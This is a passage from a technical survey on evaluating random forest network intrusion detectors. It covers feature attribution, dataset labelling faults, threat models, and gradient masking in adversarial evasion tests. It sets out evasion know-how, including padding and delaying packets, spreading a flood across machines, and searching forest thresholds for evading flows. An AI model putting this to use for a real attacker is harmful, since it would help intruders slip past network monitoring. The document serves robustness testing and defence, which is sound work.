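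With 70 features, the formula would require about $10^{21}$ mixtures. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree ensembles, avoids this by using the structure of the trees. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately, and within a tree only the features on a path can affect the result. The original version uses the training counts at each node instead of a reference flow, and its work per flow is proportional to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For a forest the size of Vacher and Owezarski's, that is at most about 590 million basic steps, and usually far fewer, since few trees fill every branch.

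*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that each SHAP explanation for a forest took 13.9 milliseconds under standard settings and 248.5 with benign training flows as the reference. The paper gives no hardware details, so these figures are only a rough guide. Explaining a million flows would take about four hours under the standard settings or nearly three days with the benign reference, while explaining 10,000 alarms would take about two minutes or 41 minutes. Operators therefore have time to explain alarms but not all traffic.

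Averaging the size of the attributions over many flows gives another overall ranking of the features. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) does this with 200 test flows and checks the ranking against a decision tree's impurity importance. Agreement between the two is mild evidence that the tree relies on the highly ranked features, but it can't show that they would be useful on another network.

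Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose using TreeSHAP explanations in forensic reports and expert testimony. They prefer XGBoost to a random forest partly because forest importance measures cannot be broken down for individual cases. That is true of impurity importance, but it is no reason to avoid forests, because TreeSHAP works on them too. A court might also read too much into TreeSHAP's exactness, which applies only to how the model's score is divided among features and does not show whether the model learned anything true about attacks.

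### Why the largest attribution may not stop the alarm

Packet rate has by far the largest attribution in the example, but changing $r$ alone from 8 to 2 lowers the score only to 0.6, which still raises an alarm. Subtracting the attribution of 0.367 from the original score gives 0.5. The actual score is higher because tree C tests the server response size when the packet rate is low, and it still outputs 0.7 for the small replies.

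The decision changes if the flow also takes the benign value of either $s$ or $w$, and both combinations give 0.4. Changing $w$ alone does nothing, but once the packet rate has changed, $w$ contributes as much as $s$, even though its attribution is half as large. A Shapley value averages over such situations, whereas the alarm depends on one of them.

The attributions also describe a change all the way to the reference flow, but as shown earlier, $r=6$ and $s=3$ are already enough to evade this forest. To find which change reverses a decision, or how small it can be, a tester has to search the forest's thresholds directly.

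### Explanations that use impossible flows

Mixing two flows can produce a record that no network exchange could generate. In the flow record worked out at the start, the forward packets had a mean size of 128 bytes and a maximum of 400. If an explanation method replaces only the mean with a benign flow's 700, the mean exceeds the maximum. A forest still scores this record, and the explanation uses that score. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this domain blindness.

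Two models that behave identically on every record that obeys the stated rules can still get different explanations, because the explanations may also depend on how the models treat records that never occur. If every record used in the explanation obeys the rules, the two models provably get identical explanations.

Their audit used four public datasets and covered a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. They ran each explanation method in a standard version and in one adapted to protocol rules, such as "the maximum is at least the mean" and "fields for TCP flags are zero in other protocols". One method, LIME, creates random variations of a flow, scores them, and fits a simple model to the scores. The adapted version of LIME draws the variations differently and repairs those that break a rule.

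In six of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, standard LIME named the same top features on every run. With the adapted version, the average overlap between runs in those six fell from 1.0 to 0.575. Two of the six used the forest, and their overlaps fell to 0.69 and 0.86. An analyst who took the perfect repeatability as a sign of reliability would have been misled. The adapted version changed the sampling and added the repair at the same time, so the audit can't separate their effects.

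El-Mahmoud and colleagues also checked whether highly ranked features mattered to the score by replacing them with average values and correlating the drop in score with the size of the attributions. For LIME, the sign of this correlation changed in five of the 12 combinations, four with the neural network, one with XGBoost and none with the forest. The forest's SHAP correlation was 0.79 in the standard version and 0.80 in the adapted one.

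That stability is only weak reassurance for TreeSHAP users. The adapted version used benign reference flows but did not repair the mixtures TreeSHAP evaluates, so the experiment never tested TreeSHAP with only mixtures that obey the rules. The check can also create impossible records when it inserts average values.

Another comparison shows how much feature rankings depend on the choice of method. It covered rankings from different configurations, each a classifier combined with an explanation method. The average rank correlation over the 66 pairs of configurations for each dataset was only 0.26 to 0.31. Some disagreement is legitimate, because different models may use different features. But LIME and SHAP disagreed even for the same neural network on NSL-KDD, where their rankings had a correlation of −0.137.

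### Finding faults in the training data

Inspection is most useful when it reveals that a detector depends on something it shouldn't. Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) give an example from water monitoring in *AquaSense-ICS*. On the first release of their dataset, a random forest reached an F1 of 0.994, averaged over the classes. They then found that the label came from a threshold rule on eight of the input columns. A single decision tree given only those columns reproduced the label with 99.5% accuracy, because threshold rules are what trees learn best. The original run also had an attack label among its inputs, which ranked eighth among the features.

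Splitting the data at random inflated the score further. Sensor readings one or two seconds apart are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test data into the training data. On the current release, the forest scored 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 when trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones.

CIC-IDS2017, the dataset behind many of the forest results described so far, has serious faults. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found errors in how its creators generated the traffic, built the flows, computed the features and assigned the labels. For example, the flow-building software closed a TCP connection too early and turned the leftover packets into a separate short flow. When the connection belonged to an attack, the leftover flow could be labelled as an attack without containing one. Engelen and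 colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets*, documented further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its follow-up, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and released corrected versions.

Some of the misses that Vacher and Owezarski report may be labelling errors. They treat every miss as a failure of the forest and describe the attacks in such reference datasets as perfectly identified. A TreeSHAP report from a model trained on the original files would also reproduce whatever the model learned from wrong labels, even if the explanation were exact.

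Correct labels aren't enough if the attack traffic is too uniform. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) describes recurring design flaws, including attacks with little variety and features that nearly give away the label. CIC-IDS2017 contains only 11 flows of Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory. Vacher and Owezarski's forest missed none of those in its test data, but with so few examples it could have succeeded by recognising some peculiarity of the staged attack. When Vacher and Owezarski tested the forest on attack types left out of its training, one at a time, it missed close to 100% of the port scans and botnet flows. This suggests that it had learned the particular attacks in its training data and little about attacks in general.

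*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool for models too large to read. Trustee takes a trained model and its training data and produces a small decision tree that imitates the model, along with a report on how far to trust it. The tree should have high fidelity, meaning that it agrees with the model on as many flows as possible. An analyst can then read the tree and look for tests that make no sense for the attack. Jacobs and colleagues used published models to show how to find evidence of shortcut learning (relying on a giveaway in the data), spurious correlations, and failures on traffic unlike the training data.

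A tree extracted to imitate a forest can leave out information that a robustness tester needs. A small tree for the example forest might raise an alarm if $r$ is above 6 or $s$ is below 3. It disagrees with the forest only when $s$ is below 3, $r$ is at most 5 and $w$ is at least 2. If 2% of the flows fall in that region, the small tree has a fidelity of 98%. But it omits $w$, so it raises an alarm for a flow with $r=5$, $s=2$ and $w=2$, which the forest scores at 0.4 and lets through. Extracted trees are useful for spotting shortcuts, but they cannot establish that a forest resists evasion.

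Judging whether a test makes sense requires knowledge of the traffic. *Automated and Explainable Denial of Service Analysis for AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) links small forward packet headers to floods of small, repetitive requests. This is a sensible account of a flooding attack, but a single attack tool with fixed settings would also produce uniform headers and the same attribution. Only data from other tools or networks can distinguish the two explanations.

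### What explanations give an attacker

A white-box attacker, who has the model file, can analyse a forest's trees to find its weaknesses, just as an analyst can. Owezarski set out to show how easily existing attacks can be modified to evade machine learning detectors, and analysed the forest's trees to explain its limits. He also evaluated a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) on the modified attack.

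Chaitou, Robert and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic weaknesses of IDSs to malicious adversarial attacks and their mitigation*, argue that flaws in a dataset's structure and content also enable evasion, regardless of how representative the data are. For example, if a detector relies on a feature that the attack doesn't need, the attacker can remove that feature and still carry out the attack. Inspecting the forest for such shortcuts therefore helps whoever finds them first, whether attacker or defender.

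Other researchers have used explanations to guide attacks. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) presents a white-box attack that uses SHAP values to identify influential inputs, and compares it with FGSM. The attack can lower a model's confidence or cause misclassification, but it targets neural networks that classify images. Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to network intrusion detectors in *XAI-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*.

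The audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the top-ranked features in an attribution are a good guide to evasion. They ran a gradient attack on their neural network and compared the features it changed with those the explanations ranked highest. The top LIME feature matched in 6.4% of cases and the top SHAP feature in none. The adapted versions did somewhat better, at 15.2% and 3.8%. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) found that attacks on an intrusion detector for connected devices also shift its attributions. A white-box attacker targeting a forest has little need of such rankings, because the model file contains the exact thresholds at which the score changes.

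## Deciding what the attacker may change in the traffic

A white-box attacker can read every threshold in a forest, but to exploit one they must send traffic whose features fall on the right side of it. A threat model therefore has to state what the attacker can change as well as what they know. The permitted changes are the set $S$ in the formula from Mądry and colleagues, and the choice of $S$ alone can decide the result.

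For the example forest, the evasion already shown, with $r=6$ and $s=3$, requires the smallest change under $L_\infty$, because any rate above 6 raises an alarm. If $s$ must stay at 2, the flow evades detection only when $r$ is at most 5 and $w$ is at least 2, which requires a change of 3.

| Features the attacker can change | Smallest $L_\infty$ change | Evading flow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$, $s$ and $w$ | 2 | $r=6$, $s=3$, $w=1$ | 0.467 |
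| $r$ and $s$ | 2 | $r=6$, $s=3$, $w=1$ | 0.467 |
| $r$ and $w$ | 3 | $r=5$, $s=2$, $w=2$ | 0.400 |
| $r$ only | none exists | none | 0.600 at the lowest |
| $s$ and $w$ | none exists | none | 0.667 at the lowest |

With a budget of 2.5, a tester would report evasion in the first two rows and perfect robustness in the other three, even though all five rows use the same trees and attack flow.

### Features the attacker controls

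An attacker who opens a connection controls the number, size and timing of the forward packets, which their own machine sends. The backward packets come from the victim's machine, and the protocol software on each side sets fields such as the TCP flags, which mark the opening and closing of a connection. Zaro used a rule of this kind and let the attacker change 42 of the 82 features.

Some features depend on both the client's and the server's traffic. The packet rate in the first worked record counts five packets from the client and four from the server, so the client only partly controls it. The client can lower the rate by waiting. It can also influence the server's replies, for example by requesting a larger page. The third row of the table is realistic only if the attacker has that kind of influence over $w$.

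*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats five features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as modifiable: the packet count and total bytes in each direction, and the duration. It does so on the grounds that attackers can split or pad packets, inject extra traffic and adjust timing. Those actions directly change only the packets the attacker sends, so treating the two backward features as modifiable requires a further assumption, which holds if the attacker runs both machines, as when an infected computer contacts its operator's server. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and can alter the length of sessions between controlled hosts.

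An attacker may also be able to change a feature in only one direction. Padding makes a packet larger, but an attacker cannot shrink a packet below the size of the data that the attack needs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) expresses such limits as a lower and an upper bound on each feature's change, $\delta_{lb} \le \delta \le \delta_{ub}$. For the example forest, the easiest evasion needs a lower rate and larger packets, which an attacker can get by waiting and padding.

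### Possible values and identities

Even a feature the attacker controls cannot take every value. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) warns that simple changes to flow records can produce negative byte counts or fractions of a packet. The protocol and the measuring software can also impose limits. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes and that some flow collectors cut off every record at a maximum duration.

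Categorical features need their own rule. They are encoded as columns of zeros and ones, and an attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can set two of them to one at the same time. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) show this in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* with JSMA, a gradient attack that changes only a few features. They applied it to a flow from Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping them open. The modified record had two destination ports, 80 and 88, which is impossible for a single flow.

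Identities are harder to satisfy because they link several columns. The worked record has a duration of 0.5 seconds, nine packets and 3,160 bytes, so its rates must be 18 packets and 6,320 bytes per second. If an attack doubles only the duration, to one second, the record still lists 18 packets per second, but the correct rate is now 9. No exchange could produce this record, even though each value is plausible by itself.

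A forest may split on duration in one tree and on packet rate in another. An attack that ignores the identity linking the two can pick the most favourable value for each tree separately, although real traffic would have to satisfy both tests at once.

One common remedy is to change only features that have few links to others. *NetDiffuser* (2026) separates such features from strongly dependent ones, such as the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the gaps between packets. The separation relies on relationships observed in the data, so it helps keep records consistent but doesn't establish that an attacker controls the selected features. Another common remedy is to change a few base features and recalculate the rest. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this with five base features.

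Recalculation works for totals and rates, but not for every statistic. The five forward packets of 60, 60, 400, 60 and 60 bytes have a standard deviation of 136 bytes. If the attacker pads them, the new standard deviation depends on which packets grew, which the totals don't show. Checking that the minimum, mean and maximum are in order also misses some impossible records. With a minimum of 60, a mean of 128 and a maximum of 400, the variance cannot exceed $(400-128)(128-60)$, so the standard deviation cannot exceed 136, yet a record with a standard deviation of 200 would pass the check.

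*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measured how often common attacks break such rules. Up to 80.3% of the generated flows were invalid. Enforcing the rules lowered the measured vulnerability by 52% to nearly 100% for most attacks, so testing without them had greatly overstated the danger. This reduction is not general, since Zaro's results for tree ensembles hardly changed when he enforced the identities.

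### Whether the attack still works

A possible flow may still be useless to the attacker. *SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023), a systematisation of research on realistic attacks, gives an example with Slowloris. The target web server closes a connection after 30 seconds of silence, and the original flow leaves gaps of 20 to 30 seconds between packets. The example includes three modified flows that might all fool a classifier.

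| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | the connection stays open and the attack works |
| 18 s | 32 s | the server closes the connection and the attack fails |
| 26 s | 24 s | impossible, because the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

Vitorino and colleagues call a flow valid if it obeys the rules of the network and coherent if it also keeps the characteristics that its kind of attack needs. The last flow is invalid. The middle one is valid but not coherent, so a detector that labels it benign has arguably made no mistake.

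Suppose the attack is a flood that overloads the victim only at a packet rate $r$ of 7 or more. The example forest raises an alarm on every flow with $r$ above 6, so a working flood sent as a single flow is always detected, whatever the attacker does to $s$ and $w$. An attacker who could send the same flood from several machines, each at a lower rate, would escape this limit, because the detector scores one flow at a time. A requirement like this minimum rate therefore applies to the whole attack, and a tester who imposes it on every flow can make a detector look more robust than it is.

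*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* shows the opposite risk. Its attack moves each malicious flow towards the average benign flow. At full strength, every malicious flow becomes that average, which a detector should let through, so the experiment counts only moves of up to 70% of the distance. Even within that limit, an attacker may not be able to produce the resulting flow.

### Putting unlike features on one scale

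He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TabAttackBench* that the usual distance measures come from image research, where all inputs are pixels and a small change is one that people cannot see. The columns of a table differ in type, distribution and meaning, so testers rescale them first.

The choice of scaling can matter more than the value of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the recorded durations run from 0 to 120 seconds and a flow lasts half a second. Under min-max scaling, which maps each feature's range to the interval from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows a change of 12 seconds, so the flow could become 25 times as long. On a natural logarithmic scale, the same $\varepsilon$ allows a change of about 10%.

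A tester can also weight the features by how hard they are to change:

$$d(x,x') = \max_j \; c_j\,|x'_j - x_j|.$$

With all the weights $c_j$ equal to 1, the closest evasion of the example forest is $r=6$ and $s=3$, at a weighted distance of 2. If the weight on packet size is raised to 4, that evasion is at a distance of 4, and the flow with $r=5$ and $w=2$ becomes the closest, at 3. Changing the weight therefore changes both the reported robustness and the weak point, even though the forest is the same.

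LowProFool, one of the attacks that He and colleagues describe, uses weights based on correlations in the data to steer changes towards features that people are less likely to notice. They also propose judging an attack by four properties: how far the record moves, how many features change, how unusual the result is, and whether the change falls on sensitive features. These measures suit a loan application that a clerk may read. Flow records arrive far too fast for anyone to inspect them all, so how hard each feature is for the attacker to change is usually a better basis for the weights, although it is harder to estimate and none of the four measures captures it directly.

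### Changing a vector and changing packets

So far, the attacker has edited numbers in a record, which a real attacker normally cannot do. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that this would require control of the software that converts traffic into features. To increase a flow's duration, a real attacker has to change the malware so that it delays its packets.

Pierazzi and colleagues call the two settings the feature space and the problem space. In network detection, the problem space contains the actual packet exchanges. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an exchange $z$ into a record $x = \varphi(z)$. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that $x+\delta$ evades the detector, while in a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a transformation $T$ of the packets such that $\varphi(T(z))$ evades it. Turning a feature-space attack into a problem-space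 attack is difficult because $\varphi$ usually has no inverse. Many exchanges can produce the same record, and some records don't correspond to any exchange.

Suppose an attack on the worked record requires a mean forward size of 200 bytes instead of 128. The client must then send 1,000 bytes in its five packets rather than 640. The four 60-byte packets look like the ones that open, acknowledge and close a connection, which normally carry no data, so the padding has to go into the 400-byte request, which grows to 760 bytes. This raises the maximum from 400 to 760, the standard deviation from 136 to 280, and the byte rate from 6,320 to 7,040 per second, even if the server replies as before.

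Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features, written $\eta$, so that the detector receives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

The side effects can help or hurt the attacker. If one tree gives a high score to flows with a maximum packet size above 500 bytes, padding added to lower another tree's score may set off the alarm anyway.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" requires an attack to specify four things: the transformations available to the attacker, the behaviour that must be preserved, how the result would look to a person inspecting it, and the preprocessing it must withstand. For traffic, the attacker might be able to delay and pad packets, and a denial-of-service attack might still have to make the server unreachable. Preprocessing could include a proxy that reassembles the packets before the detector records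 them.

They also prove two results about what a feature-space test can show. First, a real evasion can exist only if a feature-space evasion exists under the limits that follow from the real ones. So if a proof or exhaustive search shows that no record evades, and the limits allow everything the attacker can really do, no real traffic within those limits evades either. Second, an evading record proves that a real attack exists if the attacker knows transformations that can produce every permitted change exactly. That condition is realistic for the pixels of an image but rarely for flow records, so an evading flow record usually isn't enough to prove a real attack.

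Proving robustness is therefore safer with generous limits on what the attacker may change than with narrow ones. With all three features free, no change smaller than 2 evades the example forest, whatever the identities and side effects are. The "none exists" in the row where only $r$ can change is a much weaker guarantee, because a little padding would invalidate it.

Experiments confirm the gap, though its size varies. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that gradient-based perturbations lost effectiveness after the researchers saved the traffic as packet captures and extracted the features again. But attacks on real traffic can succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which changes to the packets' contents lowered detection from 99.9% to 70%. The attacker knew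 some of the features and had no access to the detector.

Pierazzi and colleagues inserted pieces of harmless apps into Android malware and evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. Both detectors were linear models, so the result is weak evidence about forests. The attack still casts doubt on distance budgets, because an attacker who can add as much harmless material as they like has no reason to keep the change small. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a limit on the feature-space change matters less for such attacks.

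### Testing tree ensembles with learned constraints

The adaptative perturbation pattern method, or A2PM, tries to keep modified flows realistic without requiring an expert to write every rule. Vitorino and colleagues designed it to learn the rules from recorded flows of each attack class. For a numerical feature, it records the lowest value $m$ and the highest value $M$, then moves the feature up or down by

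$$P = (M-m)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3. It caps the result at the recorded range and can restrict the changes to whole numbers. For categories, it replaces several columns together with a combination that already occurs in the class, while features such as the port and protocol stay locked. It needs to know the features and the detector's decisions, but not the trees.

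Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of a single step, and repeated steps can move a feature's value across the whole recorded range. If recorded floods had packet rates from 4 to 10, A2PM could lower the example attack flow's rate to 5, but if their rates ranged only from 7 to 10, it could never evade the example forest.

*Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) used A2PM to test a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and an isolation forest, which looks for unusual flows by splitting the data at random. The data came from IoT-23 and Bot-IoT, two collections of traffic from connected devices. The random forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 16. A2PM tried up to 30 times to cause a misclassification for each attack flow. Accuracy here is the share of attack flows that the model still classified correctly.

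When the models only had to separate attacks from benign traffic, all four exceeded 99% accuracy on the unmodified IoT-23 flows. Under attack, XGBoost had the lowest accuracy, at 68.35%. On Bot-IoT, LightGBM fell to 26.04% and the isolation forest to 34.31%, although the isolation forest was already below 85% before the attack. The random forest lost the least accuracy in this task.

The models also classified the type of attack. On Bot-IoT, the random forest and XGBoost fell to about 65% when any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. When A2PM targeted the benign label, the random forest kept 87.50% and XGBoost 97.14%. The benign-label results matter more for evasion, because a flood that the detector misclassifies as a port scan still raises an alarm.

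These results show that tree ensembles can be vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. They don't measure how vulnerable, because the learned ranges don't enforce arithmetic identities between features. The original A2PM paper prints one modified Slowloris flow from CIC-IDS2017, which we can check with arithmetic. The number of packets should equal the duration multiplied by the packet rate, and also the duration divided by the mean gap, plus one, because $n$ packets have $n-1$ gaps.

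| | Original flow | Flow modified by A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.0 s | 119.0 s |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.6 s | 19.4 s |
| Packets according to the rate | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Packets according to the mean gap | 9.0 | 7.1 |

The original flow is consistent, but in the modified one, one feature implies 5.1 packets and another implies 7.1. Vitorino and colleagues nevertheless describe it as valid traffic that a network could transmit. Some of the evasions in both studies may therefore depend on impossible records. A2PM can also miss evasions that exist, because it uses random steps rather than the forest's thresholds.

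The learned ranges are only a rough guide to whether an attack works. A 28-second gap may occur in the recorded Slowloris flows but still fail against a server that closes idle connections after 20 seconds, while a gap longer than any recorded might work against a server with a longer timeout.

Another weakness of Bot-IoT as a test is that only 477 of its 668,522 flows are benign, and about 143 of those were in the test data. The published accuracy excludes benign flows, so a model that labelled every flow as an attack would score 100% at separating attacks from benign traffic. After training on flows modified by A2PM, the random forest kept 99.98% accuracy at naming attacks, but that figure doesn't measure how many false alarms the model would raise.

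### How often attacks respect the constraints

For their systematisation, Vitorino and colleagues found 936 records on attacks against network detectors and defences against them, and reviewed 98 publications in detail. They list 26 evasion methods that researchers have used on such detectors and mark only five as potentially able to meet the constraints of a real network. Two of these, JSMA and OnePixel, qualify because they change few features, but Vitorino and colleagues still expect them to produce mostly harmless or impossible flows. That leaves A2PM, DoSBoundary and Polymorphic. DoSBoundary needs an expert to configure the change to each feature, and Polymorphic protects only the features that best distinguish an attack from benign traffic.

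The count covers methods, so it doesn't give the share of published experiments that used realistic flows. A researcher can add constraints to an unconstrained method, as Zaro did with FGSM and PGD. The count also comes from the developers of A2PM, whose own example breaks an identity. Still, more than 75% of the records reused earlier methods without relevant changes, so the shortcomings of a few popular methods can affect much of the literature.

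An independent survey by Apruzzese and colleagues covers more than 30 papers up to March 2021 and lists only five that altered traffic rather than feature values. In many of the others, though, the researchers checked that the modified records kept their integrity and malicious purpose.

Newer papers are often more open about this limit. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that all five of its attacks ignore the links between features and may produce records that no real flow could generate. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri and colleagues (2026) changed standardised features without applying protocol rules. They describe the result as a vulnerability of the model and do not claim that an attacker could send every modified flow.

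## Running a gradient attack on a forest

After settling what the attacker may change, a tester might run FGSM or PGD on the forest. FGSM will return every flow unchanged, and so will PGD unless it starts from a random point. This happens because the forest's score is piecewise constant, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the result is not evidence that the forest is hard to evade.

### A score with no slope

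A forest's thresholds cut the feature space into cells, and all flows in a cell get the same score. The example forest has 12 cells. The attack flow lies in the cell with $r$ above 6, $s$ below 3 and $w$ below 2, where the score is 0.867. A small move in any direction leaves the score unchanged, so its derivative with respect to each of the three features is zero. At an edge such as $r=6$, the score jumps by 0.2 and has no derivative.

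FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the derivative. Here the derivative is zero, so its sign is zero and the flow stays at $r=8$, $s=2$ and $w=1$ whether the budget is 0.1 or 10. PGD repeats the same calculation and also leaves the flow unchanged.

Estimating the derivative from the scores doesn't help much. A finite difference compares the scores at two nearby points,

$$\frac{f(x+h\,e_j)-f(x)}{h},$$

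where $e_j$ means that only feature $j$ changes and $h$ is the step. With $h=0.01$, the packet rate goes from 8 to 8.01, both scores are 0.867, and the estimate is zero. The other two features also give zero. If the flow had a rate of 5.995, the same step would cross the threshold at 6 and the estimate would be 0.2/0.01, or 20. A step of 0.001 across the threshold would give 200, so the number depends on the tester's choice of step.

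Longer steps can reveal which features matter. Lowering $r$ by 2 reduces the score to 0.667, but raising it by 2 changes nothing. Changing $w$ alone has no effect, whatever the step size. In larger forests, short steps cross thresholds more often. With 200 thresholds spread evenly over the range of $r$, a step of 0.01 crosses one about a fifth of the time, but the gradient estimate then reflects only a single nearby jump in the score.

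PGD can still appear to work if it starts at a random point within the budget, as testers often configure it to do. With a budget of 3, a random start for the attack flow has $r$ between 5 and 10 and $s$ between 0 and 5. The starting point evades the example forest when $r$ is at most 6 and $s$ is at least 3, which happens 8% of the time. Twenty restarts therefore have an 81% chance of finding at least one evasion by random guessing alone.

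### Why a zero gradient is no defence

The linear detector from the explanation of FGSM raises an alarm when its score $z$ is above zero. Suppose its operator hides $z$, so that the detector outputs only 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this output is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM stops working. The detector still makes the same decisions, and changing each feature by 1.5 still avoids the alarm.

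Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make the same point about defences in general, that hiding the gradient can make an attack fail without reducing the number of inputs that fool the model. An attacker can also find an evading flow without using a gradient.

Earlier work had already shown that forests are vulnerable. In *Evaluation of random forest classifier in security domain* (2017), Khorshidpour, Hashemi and Hamzeh designed an attack for classifiers without a differentiable boundary and used it to evade forests that detect spam and malicious PDF files. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that tree-based models are as easy to compromise as neural networks, and gives examples of barely visible image changes that fool a boosted model of 200 trees.

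Researchers call a model's gradients masked when they are of no use to an attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that masking had often misled people who tested neural networks. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference whose designers claimed, but had not proved, that they withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially under the designers' own threat models.

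"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three causes of obfuscated gradients. Non-differentiable operations or numerical errors produce "shattered" gradients, randomness in the model produces "stochastic" ones, and very long computations make gradients vanish or explode. A forest's gradients are shattered, although ordinary forests aren't designed for that purpose.

### The proposal to use forests as a shield

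In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the last layers of an image classifier with a random forest to defend it against adversarial attacks. Gradients cannot pass through the forest, and they argued that attackers could not approximate them either. They tested three of these hybrids, two on CIFAR-10 (based on AlexNet and VGG-16) and one on MNIST.

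Their main white-box test was the C&W attack, a gradient method that searches for a small input change that produces a chosen wrong label. They also trained substitute networks on the target's outputs and tested the target on FGSM examples made against those networks, counting any wrong label as a success. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | AlexNet | VGG-16 | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
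| C&W, directly on the hybrid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C&W on the original network, transferred to the hybrid | 4.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Substitute model, against the original network | 47.2 | 70.3 | 45.7 |
| Substitute model, against the hybrid | 44.9 | 69.7 | 43.1 |

The zeros show only that C&W needs a gradient. In the last two rows, the attack is the same with and without the forest, and the forest lowers its success by less than three points. The substitute attacks used a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on MNIST, where pixel values span a range of 1. With a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the forest made even less difference.

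The low transfer rates in the second row come from a mild test, so they are less impressive than they look. Ding and colleagues set the attack's confidence margin to zero, so its images only had to cross the original network's decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues recommend high-confidence examples for transfer tests because they are more likely to fool a second model.

The transfer rate also depended heavily on where the forest was attached. When Ding and colleagues attached their largest forest after the second-last activation layer, the rate rose to 36.9% for AlexNet and 57.3% for VGG-16. The forest was just as non-differentiable there, so non-differentiability cannot explain the low rate in the other position.

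They also knew of the attack by Kantchelian and colleagues, which needs no gradient, but set it aside because it handles regression trees and theirs were classification trees. Their formula for the forest averages numerical outputs from the trees, so this distinction isn't a good reason to ignore the attack. However, an attack on the hybrid would also have to work through the network's early layers, which are absent from an intrusion detector that applies a forest directly to flow features.

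### Signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues turn them into routine checks. Most of these symptoms are easy to see in the example forest.

| Check | Expected from a working attack | FGSM or PGD on the example forest, without random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | nonzero for many flows | zero for every flow off a threshold |
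| Larger budget | more evasions | no evasions, although a budget of 2 is enough |
| Unlimited budget | success on every flow | no evasions, although the attacker could choose any flow |
| Random sampling | finds nothing that the attack misses | 8% of random flows within a budget of 3 evade |

Another warning sign is a query attack that succeeds where a gradient attack fails. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a weaker white-box result means the white-box test was poor. The same check works for attacks that estimate gradients through queries. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* measured a forest trained on UNSW-NB15 and found an average accuracy of 0.806 under a finite-difference attack and 0.184 under a random search.

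None of these signs is conclusive by itself. A budget curve can be flat because no evasion exists within the budgets tested, as with the example forest at budgets below 2. Only a proof or an exact search can distinguish that case from a failed attack, which is why Zaro used one.

A common rule is that PGD should beat FGSM. When it doesn't, masked gradients are one explanation, and another is that PGD's steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested both attacks on a neural network and found that PGD was weaker than FGSM with ten steps of 0.01 but stronger with ten steps of 0.05 or more. The paper attributes this to the clipping after each step, but step size is a better explanation, because ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1 and the largest budget was 0.3.

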